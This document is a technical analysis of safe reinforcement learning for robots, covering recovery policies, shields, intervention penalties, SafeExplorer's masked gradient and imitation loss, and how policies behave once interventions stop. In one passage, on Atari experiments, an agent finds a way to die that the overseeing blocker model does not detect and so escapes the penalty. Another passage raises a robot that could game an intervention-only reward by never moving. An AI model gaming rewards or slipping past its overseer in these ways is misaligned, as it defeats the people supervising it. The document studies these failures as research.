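The second is much more demanding, because $\varepsilon$ is an amount of return but is used here to bound a probability. A policy that falls 1 short of the best return has $\varepsilon=1$, and a bound of 1 on a probability guarantees nothing about safety. $F_{\text{mix}}$ is bounded by the recovery policy's estimated risk at the start plus up to $(\sigma+\eta)/(1-\gamma)$, where $\sigma$ allows for errors in $\bar Q$. One of the experiments used $\eta=0.08$, which adds 8 to this bound, although $F_{\text{mix}}$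 is a probability. The theorem is a good reason to design the method this way, but it doesn't guarantee that the policies PPO found are safe.

The proof also requires the set of blocked actions to be *partial*, meaning that wherever the rule blocks one action, it permits another. SAILR's rule satisfies this for any $\eta\ge0$ if the recovery policy chooses from the same actions as the main policy, because the action with the lowest estimated risk is never riskier than recovery. Without this condition, a policy can collect reward before an unavoidable override. If it receives a reward of 1 now and the override comes 500 steps later, then at $\gamma=0.99$ the penalty must exceed 152 to outweigh that reward. Any fixed penalty becomes too small if the delay is long enough.

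The legged robot's recovery policy overrides every action outside the safe region, so the region isn't partial. Ending the episode at the edge of the region would give a valid $\tilde J$ and an unbiased gradient for it, but SAILR's guarantees wouldn't apply.

It also matters that rewards are non-negative. If a task gives a reward of $-0.1$ per step until it is finished, never finishing gives a return of $-10$ at $\gamma=0.99$. A policy that can't yet finish would do better to trigger an override immediately, which ends the episode with a penalty of 1.

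### Does SAILR leave a bias uncorrected?

Under SAILR, the robot produces rollouts that mix actions from the learned policy and the recovery policy, but the program cuts each one at the first override, so the recovery policy's actions never enter the policy update. PPO's usual approximations remain, but there is no score bias to correct. Daneshmand and colleagues therefore misdescribe the algorithm when they write that it optimises the policy on mixed rollouts without correcting the bias that their masked gradient removes.

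A fair objection is that $\tilde J$ isn't $J_{\text{mix}}$. Daneshmand and colleagues expect the recovery policy to remain active after training, in which case SAILR gives up return that the mixed policy could have earned. In the two-state example, SAILR makes "fast" less likely while the masked gradient makes it more likely, and each is correct for its own objective.

### SAILR in simulation

In the first task, a point robot earned reward for moving quickly around a circle of radius 5, but had to keep its horizontal position within 2.5 of the centre, which put much of the circle off limits. The recovery policy braked to a stop. Wagener and colleagues estimated its risk in three ways: with neural networks trained on ten million examples, an exact model of the robot, and a model with half the correct mass. Over ten seeds, all three versions had fewer violations during training than three methods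 that treat safety as a constraint on the optimisation, and were safer and earned higher returns afterwards.

The second task was HalfCheetah with one body part confined to heights between 0.4 and 1, over eight seeds. SAILR had orders of magnitude fewer training violations than the constrained methods, and its returns after training were comparable to those of constrained policy optimisation, the best-known of them. Versions that planned 16 steps ahead were also safe without overrides. A simpler version that checked only the next step had no violations in training but was consistently unsafe afterwards, probably because its blocked set wasn't partial, as there may be no good action left by the time the next step looks dangerous.

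Varying the penalty supports this explanation. With the 16-step planner, the agent learned to be safe under any nonzero penalty, but with the one-step check it needed a relatively large one. With both, larger penalties gave safer policies and lower returns.

The main experiments used a pessimistic risk estimate that counted closeness to danger as well as failure. When the estimate for the point robot counted only failures, the version with the exact model was the only one that trained safely and achieved a high return. SAILR therefore needs either a good risk estimate or a deliberately pessimistic one.

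### Penalties that let the episode continue

A milder change keeps the episode going and alters only the reward at the override. Of the two options that Alshiekh and colleagues offer for a replaced action, passing on the substitute's reward keeps $J_{\text{mix}}$ as the objective, while punishment changes it. With a fixed penalty $c$ at each override, the objective becomes

$$J_c=J_{\text{mix}}-c\,\mathbb{E}[\text{discounted number of overrides}].$$

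For both options, they argue that any algorithm that converges on ordinary decision problems also converges with the shield on, provided the learner observes the shield's state and the rule for choosing substitute actions stays fixed. As with the penalties for projection, scoring the proposed action with the penalised return gives an unbiased estimate of $\nabla J_c$.

Their experiment on a 15-by-9 grid gives limited evidence that penalties can hurt learning. A robot had to visit two regions while another agent circled the centre. The robot found the best path only when it submitted three ranked actions at each step and received no penalty for the blocked ones. If the best path never needed the shield, it was still the best path under the penalties, so they probably interfered with exploration rather than changing the objective. But the robot also missed the best path when it submitted only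 one action per step, and on another grid a penalised version did well.

Several robot-learning methods penalise the policy when a person takes over. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes one of them, RLIF, which gives a negative reward when an intervention starts and so doesn't have to assume that the person's corrections are near-optimal. *Res-HIL* (2026) spreads the penalty over the three steps before the takeover, with the largest share on the last. It penalises only the first few takeovers in an episode so that the penalties don't outweigh a sparse task reward.

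Spreading the penalty backwards would bias the usual policy gradient estimator for the penalised return, because that estimator drops rewards from before the action it is scoring. The last action before a takeover helps determine whether the two earlier steps receive penalties, so the program should weight all three scores by the full penalty.

### Human blockers in Atari games

When the overseer in Saunders and colleagues' experiments blocked an action, the agent received a penalty in place of the game's reward. A comparison agent received penalties for catastrophes, but nobody blocked its actions. Its penalty exceeded the highest achievable return by 46 in Pong and by 15,000 in Road Runner, so no return could make up for a catastrophe, but the agent kept causing them in all three games tested.

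In Pong, the agent kept attempting catastrophic actions because of forgetting. Once an agent avoids an error, it gets no more data about that error, and later updates can undo what it learned. After the blocked agent had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action still drifted between $10^{-9}$ and 0.3. It attempted about 0.012 catastrophes per episode, which fell to 0.003 when the researchers switched learning off. A correct gradient for the penalised return doesn't prevent forgetting, because a batch without catastrophes contains no penalties.

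Space Invaders showed the opposite problem. The agent wasn't allowed to shoot its own defensive barriers. After the overseer blocked it from shooting the left one, it stayed to the left of that barrier and for many episodes never went under the other two. The overseer would have needed an estimated 70 hours to collect enough examples, so the researchers started the agent in the middle or on the right in some episodes.

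In Road Runner, dying at the right moment let the agent repeat an easy level for more points. The model that had taken over from the human blocked the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found a way to die that the model didn't detect, and so escaped the penalty. Correcting labelling mistakes in the model's training data and retraining it cut the death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame.

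### How large should the penalty be?

Suppose a robot can take one of three routes. The slow route always earns 1. The edge route passes close to the boundary of the safe region. It earns 2 nine times in ten, but otherwise the robot slips, the recovery policy takes over, and the robot earns nothing. The third route always leaves the safe region, and the recovery policy then carries the robot to a reward of 2. Without a recovery policy, the third route would earn nothing and the edge route would still average 1.8, so the edge route is best for $J$.

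| Route | No penalty | $c=0.1$ | $c=1$ | $c=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Edge | 1.8 | 1.79 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Recovery every time | 2 | 1.9 | 1 | −8 |

If the penalty is below about 0.22, the best policy for $J_c$ relies on the recovery policy in every episode. If the penalty is above 8, the best policy takes the slow route and avoids a good one because of an occasional slip. The gradient can be unbiased for $J_c$ at any of these penalties, so a better estimator wouldn't help.

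A suitable penalty may not exist. If the edge route gave a reward of 1.2 instead of 2, it would average 1.08. It would then beat the third route only with a penalty above 1.02 and the slow route only with a penalty below 0.8, so no penalty would let it beat both.

The penalty's effect also depends on whether the program applies it once per intervention or at every recovery step. Daneshmand and colleagues subtract 1 at each recovery step in one of their baselines. Over the Ant's average recovery of 159 steps, with $\gamma=0.99$, that amounts to a single penalty of about 80. The main policy therefore receives a larger total penalty when the recovery policy is slow, even though it can only partly control how long recovery takes.

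With a projection filter, the main policy can usually avoid the penalty by proposing the corrected action itself, which gives the same result. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) argue in *Safety Filtering While Training* that an optimal policy would therefore never need correcting. This is true for a deterministic policy with any positive penalty, however small. A Gaussian policy with fixed noise can't avoid every correction, so the size of the penalty matters.

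In the cart example, the speed limit is 0.2, the reward is the executed speed, and proposals have a standard deviation of 0.1. With a penalty of $w$ times the squared correction, the best mean proposal is 0.38 at $w=0.1$, 0.29 at $w=1$, 0.18 at $w=10$ and 0.07 at $w=100$. Raising $w$ from 0.1 to 100 reduces the share of proposals the filter corrects from 96% to 10%, but the cart then averages only about a third of the speed limit.

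Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues found a similar pattern with PPO on a simulated Crazyflie, a small quadrotor. The task was to fly a figure of eight in five seconds, and the maximum return was 250. The position limits were 5% smaller than the figure, so the best safe flight ran along the boundary. Their projection filter used a 20-step prediction horizon. They stored the proposed action for PPO, as the unbiased estimator requires, and started every training episode from a safe state.

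| Penalty weight | Return with filter | Return without filter | Rate of change of motor commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 9.4 |
| 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 7.5 |
| 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 3.8 |
| 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 3.0 |

With the filter on, the returns have standard deviations of about 14, so the first three weights are hard to tell apart. The column without the filter shows how much the policies trained with small penalties depended on it. A weight of 10 removed that dependence in terms of return, but lowered the return with the filter on by about 3 points. Without the filter, the drone still broke the constraints at every weight.

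The gain in return over ordinary training was modest. PPO trained without a filter, but with a well-chosen penalty for constraint violations, reached 210.3 when tested with the filter. The larger benefit was safety during training, where violations fell from 67% to 0.22% of steps. In real Crazyflie flights, where the maximum return was 375, weights of 0.1, 1 and 10 gave returns of 314, 316 and 306, compared with 312 for the better of two baselines trained without the filter.

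*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) penalizes the distance between the proposed and filtered actions instead of the squared distance. The squared penalty has almost no slope near the boundary, so it barely penalizes small corrections. With the unsquared distance, the penalty grows at the same rate for small corrections as for large ones.

Raising the penalty weight doesn't always reduce interventions. In the pendulum experiment of Markgraf and colleagues, the reward penalty against action aliasing cut A2C's interventions from 170 per test episode to 1.0 at a weight of 0.1 and to 0.5 at a weight of 0.5. At a weight of 1, however, the average rose to 51, with a standard deviation of 80, which suggests that training failed in some runs and worked in the rest.

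## Value estimates and imitation where recovery takes over

Masking corrects the scores but leaves two problems. PPO still needs value estimates for states where the recovery policy acts, and errors in those estimates bias the update. With masking alone, the main policy also doesn't learn how to act in those states. Daneshmand and colleagues address the first problem with a formula for the return of a whole recovery and the second with an imitation loss.

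### The value of a recovery segment

A *recovery segment* lasts from the moment the recovery policy takes over until the robot re-enters the safe region or falls. Suppose the recovery policy takes over in state $s_t$ and acts for $k$ steps, and let $G=\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\gamma^j r_{t+j}$ be the discounted reward during those steps. If the dynamics and the recovery policy are both deterministic, only one path leads out of $s_t$, so the expected return is the return along that path:

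$$V_{\text{mix}}(s_t)=\begin{cases}G+\gamma^k\,V_{\text{mix}}(s_{t+k}) & \text{if the robot re-enters the safe region}\\ G & \text{if it falls.}\end{cases}$$

Daneshmand and colleagues call this the analytic recovery value. It still relies on the critic to predict the value at re-entry, but it needs no predictions inside the segment.

SafeExplorer sets every reward in the segment to zero, except that the last step of a failed recovery keeps the environment's reward, $r_{\text{term}}$. Segments on HalfCheetah average about five steps. In a five-step segment with $\gamma=0.99$, if the robot re-enters at a state worth 100, the segment's first state is worth $0.99^5\times100=95.1$. If the robot falls on the fifth step and $r_{\text{term}}=-1$, the first state is worth $0.99^4\times(-1)=-0.96$.

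The fall itself carries almost no penalty. On the Go1, $r_{\text{term}}$ is zero, and the Ant receives its usual survival bonus of 1 on the step where it falls, minus small control and contact penalties. Falling lowers the return mainly by ending all future reward. As with SAILR, this deterrent fails if future returns are negative, because ending the episode then gives a higher return than continuing.

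### Why SafeExplorer overwrites every step

GAE uses the prediction at every step, so correcting only the first state of the segment isn't enough. Suppose the last safe action before the five-step recovery earned a reward of 1, in a state near the boundary that the critic correctly values at 94. The re-entry value of 100 is also correct, but the critic predicts only 60 at each of the five recovery states. With $\lambda=0.95$ and no further surprises after re-entry, the last safe action gets these advantages:

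| Values used inside the segment | Advantage of the last safe action |
|---|---|
| Critic's predictions at all five states | −6.97 |
| Analytic value at the first state only | −5.23 |
| Analytic value at all five states | +1.15 |

Only the last row is correct. The other two would make a better-than-average action less likely.

SafeExplorer therefore replaces the stored value at every offset $j$ in the segment, with $\gamma^{k-j}V(s_{t+k})$ after a success and $\gamma^{k-1-j}r_{\text{term}}$ after a failure. Each temporal-difference residual inside a successful segment is then

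$$0+\gamma\cdot\gamma^{k-j-1}V(s_{t+k})-\gamma^{k-j}V(s_{t+k})=0,$$

and the same cancellation happens after a failure. The segment adds nothing to the GAE sum. If the last safe action was taken in state $s$ and earned $r$, its residual after a successful recovery is $r+\gamma^{k+1}V(s_{t+k})-V(s)$, as if the action and the whole recovery were one long transition.

These overwritten values depend on how the recovery turned out. At a step the main policy controlled, using that outcome in the baseline would bias the policy gradient, because the outcome depends on the action. Recovery steps have no score for the value to multiply, so overwriting values there doesn't cause this bias.

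The recovery doesn't fully collapse into one transition, because GAE still applies a factor of $\gamma\lambda$ for every recovery step. After $k$ recovery steps, a residual at re-entry reaches the last safe action with weight $(\gamma\lambda)^{k+1}$, whereas a true single transition would give it $\gamma^{k+1}\lambda$. For five steps, the weight is 0.69 instead of 0.89. For the Ant's average of 159 steps, it is 0.00005 instead of 0.19. Daneshmand and colleagues defend the smaller weight by arguing that the recovery policy determines where the robot ends up more than the last safe action does. To get the larger weight, an implementation could set $\lambda=1$ at recovery steps only. The critic's predictions inside the segment would then cancel without any overwriting.

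The program trains the critic on all steps when it uses the analytic value. The comparison version, which uses a purely learned critic, leaves recovery steps out of the critic's loss to avoid fitting predictions to other predictions. But GAE still uses that critic's prediction at the first recovery state, even though the critic was never trained on recovery states. Some of the benefit credited to the analytic value may therefore come from training the critic on those states, which Wigmore and colleagues did with an ordinary learned critic.

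### When the dynamics are random

With noisy physics, recovery from the same state can succeed one time and end in a fall the next. Suppose the five-step recovery succeeds 90% of the time. Its first state is worth $0.9\times95.1-0.1\times0.96=85.5$, but the overwrite stores 95.1 if the recovery succeeds and $-0.96$ if it fails. The stored value is still correct on average if the critic is right at re-entry, but it has a standard deviation of about 29.

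Restarting a simulator from the same state $M$ times and averaging the results divides the variance of this noise by $M$, but this isn't possible on a physical robot. Daneshmand and colleagues use a single sample and expect the noise to be small because recovery controllers are usually close to deterministic.

They also trained on HalfCheetah with random noise added to every action. A standard deviation of 0.05 made little difference. At 0.10, the mean reward dropped from 4,609 to 2,813, and the number of falls rose from 164 to 388. The noise disturbed the walking and the recovery as well as the value estimates, so we can't tell from this how much the single-sample values contributed to the decline.

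### What zeroed rewards do to the learning signal

If recovery steps kept their real rewards, the program could still use the analytic value by adding the discounted rewards remaining in the segment to each overwritten value. Setting recovery rewards to zero is a separate choice that changes the objective by an amount that depends on the length of the recovery.

Suppose walking earns 1 per step indefinitely, so a safe state is worth $1/(1-0.99)=100$. If rewards during recovery are set to zero, a state that starts a five-step recovery is worth 95.1, and one that starts a 159-step recovery is worth 20.2. If the recovery policy would otherwise have earned 1 per step, zeroing amounts to a penalty of 4.9 for the short recovery and about 80 for the long one. The designer doesn't set this penalty directly, because it depends on the task's reward scale.

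### Imitating successful recoveries

The main policy's behaviour outside the safe region doesn't affect $J_{\text{mix}}$ as long as the region stays fixed. But SafeExplorer's region grows during training, so the main policy keeps starting to act in states where only the recovery policy has acted before. Learning something about those states beforehand would help, especially if the recovery policy often fails.

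Daneshmand and colleagues therefore add a loss that makes the recovery policy's actions more likely under the main policy, but only in segments that ended back in the safe region:

$$L_{\text{im}}(\theta)=-\frac{\lambda_{\text{im}}}{N_{\text{rec}}}\sum_{t:\,s_t\notin\mathcal R}o_t\,\log\pi_\theta(a_t^{\text{rec}}|s_t).$$

Here $a_t^{\text{rec}}$ is the recovery action, $N_{\text{rec}}$ is the number of recovery steps in the minibatch, and $\lambda_{\text{im}}$ is an adjustable weight. The gate $o_t$ is 1 if the segment succeeded and 0 if the robot fell. A segment still running when the batch ends counts as a success. The loss does not use the recovery policy's own probabilities, so the recovery controller can be deterministic.

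A deterministic recovery policy always takes the same action in a given state, so the gate selects the states in which the main policy should copy that action rather than selecting the better of several actions.

**This term is a deliberate bias.** Recovery states contribute nothing to $\nabla J_{\text{mix}}$, so any positive weight generally makes the combined update biased for $\nabla J_{\text{mix}}$. In the two-state example, the recovery policy always plays "slow" at $s_2$. If we count that as a success, the combined update is

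$$p(1-p)-\lambda_{\text{im}}\,p,$$

which is zero at $p=1-\lambda_{\text{im}}$. At SafeExplorer's default weight of 0.001, training settles at $p=0.999$ and loses only 0.001 of the best possible $J_{\text{mix}}$. At a weight of 0.5 it settles at $p=0.5$, and at 1 the main policy learns never to play "fast". Scoring the executed action was also a form of imitation, but the returns determined its strength. Here the designer chooses it.

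The loss can also affect behaviour inside the safe region. For a Gaussian policy, the derivative of the log-probability with respect to $\log\sigma$ is $z^2-1$, where $z$ is the action's distance from the mean in standard deviations. For a recovery action with $z=20$, the derivative is 399. SafeExplorer shares each $\sigma$ across all states, so copying such an action could increase the random variation in normal walking.

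Without the gate, the loss is ordinary supervised cloning of the recovery policy, on states that the mixed policy visited. This resembles DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), a 2011 imitation-learning algorithm in which the learner acts, a teacher labels the states it reaches with the correct actions, and the learner trains on all the labels collected so far. Unlike DAgger, the ungated loss has labels only for recovery states, and PPO discards them after each batch. The imitation ends once the main policy no longer leaves the safe region.

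The ablations compare the gated loss against no imitation and against a softer gate, but not against plain cloning of every segment. They are good evidence that imitation helps on the Ant, but they don't show how much of the benefit comes from leaving out failures. The gate can make little difference on HalfCheetah, where only 0.21% of recoveries fail.

### How much imitation, and how to gate it

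Daneshmand and colleagues varied the weight on two of their three robots, with ten seeds per setting. The table gives mean reward and the total number of falls during training.

| $\lambda_{\text{im}}$ | HalfCheetah reward | HalfCheetah falls | Ant reward | Ant falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-4}$ | 2,781 | 200 | 1,874 | 2,412 |
| $10^{-3}$ | 4,770 | 33 | 2,936 | 423 |
| $10^{-2}$ | 5,886 | 142 | 3,038 | 531 |
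| $10^{-1}$ | 5,258 | 112 | 2,136 | 168 |
| $1$ | 5,352 | 236 | 1,010 | 7,738 |

They chose $10^{-3}$ because it gave the fewest falls on HalfCheetah, although $10^{-2}$ gave more reward there. They used the same weight on the Go1 without testing others. The fall counts are very noisy, with standard deviations often as large as the means, so small differences between them are weak evidence. A weight of $10^{-4}$ appears too low on both robots. A weight of 1 is too high on the Ant, whose recovery policy is the least reliable of the three, but does little harm to reward on HalfCheetah.

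The loss also averages over steps, so a 159-step recovery has about 32 times the influence of a five-step one. Giving each recovery segment equal influence increased reward and reduced falls on HalfCheetah but had the opposite effects on the Ant, so the researchers kept the simpler per-step average.

The **soft gate** replaces the 0-or-1 outcome with the change in the critic's value over the segment, $\gamma^kV(s_{t+k})-V(s_t)$, shifted to average zero in each minibatch. It was meant to reward good recoveries more than mediocre ones. On HalfCheetah it led to 1,215 falls, compared with 73 without imitation. On the Ant it cut falls from 35,481 to 11,745, but the hard gate had 866. A variant with a different value estimate also did far worse than the hard gate on both robots.

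The formula has a more basic flaw than the signal from failed recoveries, which Daneshmand and colleagues blame. With zeroed rewards and deterministic dynamics, the analytic value satisfies $V_{\text{mix}}(s_t)=\gamma^kV_{\text{mix}}(s_{t+k})$ for every success. With an exact critic, the soft weight at the start of every successful recovery would therefore be zero before the shift, so any weight a success gets there in practice comes from critic error.

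Shifting the weights to zero mean can also make the weight of a successful segment negative. If two successful segments have raw weights of 10 and 2, the shifted weights are $4$ and $-4$, and the update pushes the main policy away from the second recovery even though it worked. A negative weight pushes the log-probability down without limit. For a Gaussian policy, this push grows with the action's distance from the policy's mean.

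### Learning from human takeovers

For many robots, the recovery policy is a person. In *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018), a human driver takes the wheel whenever the learner seems to be entering an unsafe region, and hands it back once the car is safe. The driver's decision serves as the safe region, and the resulting mixed policy has the same form as the legged robot's. HG-DAgger then trains by supervised learning on only the human's recovery actions, whereas masking discards those steps and keeps the learner's own. HG-DAgger has no outcome gate.

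HG-DAgger is designed to give the expert driver uninterrupted control. The original DAgger can switch between learner and expert at random on every step, which a driver may experience as lag in the steering. In a simulated task of weaving between parked cars, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger, which became unstable in later rounds.

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020) prove in *Learning from Interventions* that a policy can imitate an expert's recoveries almost perfectly and still do arbitrarily badly at avoiding situations that require them. Their method imitates the expert's actions and also learns from the timing of interventions. It treats the learner's actions as good enough while the expert doesn't intervene, and as bad in the last few steps before a takeover.

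They tested this on a tenth-scale car taking a sharp right turn. HG-DAgger needed fewer expert samples to stop colliding, 223 compared with 311, but the car ended up swerving suddenly, probably because HG-DAgger's data consisted largely of emergency corrections. Its jerkiness score was 0.0217, compared with 0.0135 for the new method and 0.0114 for the human. SafeExplorer's imitation loss uses the same kind of data, but its policy gradient also trains on the safe steps before a takeover.

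A penalty for takeovers can also replace the imitation loss. In *RLIF*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) make this penalty the only reward, with $-1$ on the step just before an intervention and 0 on every other step. They give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. The car should learn to avoid that situation rather than copy the braking. On average, their method did two to three times as well as the best DAgger variants, with a larger advantage when the expert was worse.

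This works only if people intervene for the right reasons. A robot that never moves would get a perfect score unless its supervisor also took over when it stalled. *Q-OIL* (2026) gives some evidence that people intervene when progress slows. Eight participants supervised a simulated robot arm on three tasks, and the robot had been making less progress than usual just before they took over. However, the human's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, so *Q-OIL* treats them as soft guidance.

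That result also shows a limit of an outcome gate. A takeover can end well even if many of its actions were no better than what the robot would have done, and the gate would still let the policy imitate all of them. As an alternative, *Harnessing human expertise for high-precision robotic assembly in industrialized construction* (2026) treats the human's actions as ordinary off-policy transitions in training, so the critic learns their value from what followed.

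Human takeovers also tend to come late. *Improving While Deployed* (2026) shifts drivers' recorded corrections earlier in half-second steps, so that the car might change lanes before the danger is close. An earlier correction isn't always better, so a separate model learns to score the shifted versions alongside the recorded drive and the car's own plans.

All of these methods need a log that records more than the executed actions. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) recommends recording what triggered each takeover, the proposed and executed actions, and the outcome. It also separates takeovers that only prevent damage from those that also finish the task. If a person catches a cup before the robot drops it, the robot gets a useful example of avoiding a drop, but not of washing the cup.

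## How the policy behaves once interventions stop

Suppose an engineer trains a policy with the recovery policy on, then switches it off. In the two-state example, let "fast" at $s_2$ have a reward of $-10$. The recovery policy never plays "fast", so this reward never appears in the training data. Acting alone, the main policy earns

$$J=(1-p)\cdot1+p\,\big[(1-p)\cdot2+p\cdot(-10)\big]=1+p-12p^2.$$

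At $p=1/2$, the gradient of $J$ is $-2.75$, while the gradient of $J_{\text{mix}}=1+p$ is $+0.25$. Above $p=1/24$, every update that raises $J_{\text{mix}}$ lowers $J$. When training reaches $p=0.99$, $J_{\text{mix}}$ is 1.99 and $J$ is $-9.77$.

This happens without any estimation error, because $J_{\text{mix}}$ itself rewards relying on the recovery policy. The shared parameter worsens the problem by carrying the preference for "fast" over to $s_2$. Separate parameters would not solve it, because the main policy would keep its untrained 50–50 choice at $s_2$, which averages $-4$ without recovery. $J$ would then be $1-5p$, where $p$ is now the probability of "fast" at $s_1$, so it would still fall as training raised $p$.

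### A bound on the gap between the two returns

Daneshmand and colleagues prove that

$$|J-J_{\text{mix}}|\le\frac{2\,r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\beta,$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible size of a reward and $\beta$ is the share of time, with later steps discounted, that the main policy would spend outside the safe region if it acted alone.

The proof uses the performance difference lemma, which expresses the difference between two policies' returns in terms of one policy's advantages:

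$$J-J_{\text{mix}}=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\nu,\,a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[A_{\text{mix}}(s,a)\big].$$

Here $\nu$ is the discounted distribution of states that the main policy visits when it runs alone. Inside the safe region, the mixed policy also draws its actions from $\pi_\theta$, so the advantages average to zero. Outside it, advantages have magnitude at most $2r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, and the main policy spends a fraction $\beta$ of its time there. Multiplying these factors gives the bound. In the two-state example, the main policy reaches $s_2$ with probability $p$ and plays "fast" there with probability $p$. The advantage of that action is $-10-2=-12$, so the lemma gives $-12p^2$, which equals $J-J_{\text{mix}}$.

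The bound is loose because it treats every step outside the region as the worst possible one. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $r_{\max}=10$, it multiplies $\beta$ by 200,000. Two discounted returns can differ by at most 2,000, so the bound is informative only if $\beta$ is below 1%. Even a robot that rarely leaves the region might not meet that condition. If the main policy has at most a 0.1% chance of leaving at each step, the derivation guarantees only that $\beta$ is at most 9%, because it allows for a robot that never returns.

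We also can't measure $\beta$ directly during training, because the recovery policy takes over when the robot leaves the region and we don't see how long the main policy would have stayed outside. We can measure the recovery rate $\alpha$, but it also depends on the speed of the recovery policy. A slow recovery policy can make $\alpha$ higher than $\beta$, while a fast one can keep $\alpha$ low even if the main policy would never have returned.

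Daneshmand and colleagues tried to bound $\beta$ by $\alpha$ plus a term for how much the main and recovery policies' actions differ. When the recovery policy is deterministic and the main policy is Gaussian, that term is $1/(1-\gamma)=100$, which makes the bound useless because a share of time can't exceed 1. They describe finding a certified bound from observable quantities as an open problem.

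A simpler argument gives such a bound. Let $T$ be the first step at which the robot is outside the safe region. Until then, the main policy and the mixed policy behave identically, so

$$|J-J_{\text{mix}}|=\Big|\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^T\big(V_\pi(s_T)-V_{\text{mix}}(s_T)\big)\big]\Big|\le\frac{2\,r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}[\gamma^T],$$

where $V_\pi$ is the value of a state if the main policy acts alone. If an episode never leaves the region, $\gamma^T$ counts as zero. Training episodes show $T$ directly, and $\beta$ itself can't exceed $\mathbb{E}[\gamma^T]$. This bound is never weaker than the published one, because the first step outside already contributes $(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[\gamma^T]$ to $\beta$. If one episode in a hundred leaves the region, the gap is at most 20 in discounted return. If nearly every episode leaves early, the bound is close to 2,000 and someone has to test the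 policy without recovery.

### Measured gaps

Testing without recovery is easy in simulation. Daneshmand and colleagues paused training after every fourth PPO update and ran the main policy alone for five episodes, sampling its actions as in training. The table gives averages over the last 20% of training, with ten seeds per robot.

| Robot | Return with recovery | Return without recovery | Gap | Recovery rate | Falls per episode without recovery |
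|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4,671 | 4,670 | 0 ± 16 | 0% | 0.00 |
| Ant | 2,906 | 2,912 | −6 ± 30 | 0% | 0.12 |
| Go1 | 5,384 | 4,800 | 584 ± 222 | 4.8% | 0.39 |

On the Go1, the gap fell from about 1,750 early in training to 584, or 11% of the return with recovery. Daneshmand and colleagues argue that the table supports the structure of their bound, since the only robot with a remaining gap is also the only one that still uses its recovery policy.

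The definitions of the safe regions explain much of this pattern. On HalfCheetah, the final region contains every state short of a fall. The recovery policy therefore cannot take over during about the last 18% of training under the published schedule, and the gap is close to zero by construction. On the Ant, the final region extends down to a body height of about 0.34 metres, and a fall is anything below 0.30 metres. The Go1's recovery policy still takes over at a tilt of about 11 degrees at the end of training, although only a tilt beyond 60 degrees counts as a fall, so the Go1 never trains at the larger tilts without intervention.

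The numerical check of the bound has another weakness. The theorem concerns discounted returns, which can't exceed 1,000 with the values of $r_{\max}$ and $\gamma$ above. The measured returns are far larger, so they must be undiscounted totals over whole episodes. Daneshmand and colleagues report that the Ant's mean absolute gap of 9.3 is within its bound of 48, but that bound applies to discounted returns and the gap was measured in undiscounted ones.

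A small gap doesn't show that a policy is safe. If the safe region covers every state, $J$ and $J_{\text{mix}}$ are equal even for a policy that always falls. The Ant has no measurable gap, but still falls in about one episode in eight.

### Training with recovery, testing without it

A separate set of evaluations compared training methods with recovery switched off. This time, the main policy took its mean action instead of sampling. The table shows average returns.

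| Training method | HalfCheetah | Ant | Go1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, never had recovery | 3,525 | 299 | 3,555 |
| Masked gradient, learned critic | 3,266 | 404 | 1,275 |
| Masked gradient, analytic recovery value | 3,421 | 433 | 3,196 |
| SafeExplorer (also imitates successful recoveries) | 4,585 | 3,124 | 4,821 |

Once interventions stopped, policies trained with masking alone did no better than ordinary PPO. On the Go1, the version with a learned critic did much worse. Adding imitation helped most on the Ant, where it also cut falls during the evaluations from 688 to 90. This fits the theory, because only imitation trains the main policy directly outside the safe region. On HalfCheetah, the standard deviations are around 1,000 or more, so the differences are weak evidence.

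The version with the mismatched log-probabilities gives a biased estimate of the gradient of $J_{\text{mix}}$, but without recovery it did better than either masked version on the two robots where it was tested, reaching 4,863 on HalfCheetah and 1,215 on the Ant.

These HalfCheetah and Ant policies trained with wider safe regions than in the main experiments. On HalfCheetah, recovery became impossible about halfway through training, so the main policy had a long time to train alone.

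A policy can remain dependent on recovery when the region stays tight, as happened with Walker2D, a simulated two-legged walker. In the configuration with the fewest falls, the recovery policy was still in control for 27% of steps late in training. The return was 636 with recovery and 260 without it. PPO trained without recovery reached 861 in the same kind of test. Daneshmand and colleagues conclude that this walker needs its recovery policy permanently.

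### Widening the safe region gradually

SafeExplorer widens its safe region at a constant rate during training, which moves $J_{\text{mix}}$ closer to $J$. The main policy gradually trains in more states, while the recovery policy still covers the rest.

Daneshmand and colleagues compared this schedule with regions of fixed size, using ten seeds per setting. The percentages are shares of each robot's maximum radius.

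| Safe region | HalfCheetah return | HalfCheetah falls | Ant return | Ant falls | Go1 return | Go1 falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 25% | 3,053 | 1,400 | 990 | 4 | 2,852 | 2,010 |
| Fixed at 50% | 2,272 | 3,487 | 1,322 | 8,233 | 5,409 | 390 |
| Fixed at 75% | 3,154 | 5,038 | 724 | 17,854 | 5,558 | 813 |
| Fixed at 100% | 3,904 | 3,746 | 469 | 25,700 | 5,817 | 1,466 |
| Growing | 3,855 | 15 | 2,698 | 866 | 5,509 | 830 |

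The schedule was clearly better on HalfCheetah and the Ant. On HalfCheetah, a region fixed at full size gave a similar return but about 240 times as many falls, because the recovery policy never acted and the method reduced to PPO. On the Ant, the smallest fixed region almost eliminated falls, but its return of 990 is about what the robot would get for surviving 1,000 steps without going anywhere.

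On the Go1, a region fixed at half size gave nearly the same return as the schedule and led to fewer than half as many falls. The schedule's advantage there is that it avoids a search for the right size, which would itself cause falls. All the returns in the table include help from the recovery policy, so they don't show which fixed region would produce the main policy that relies least on that help.

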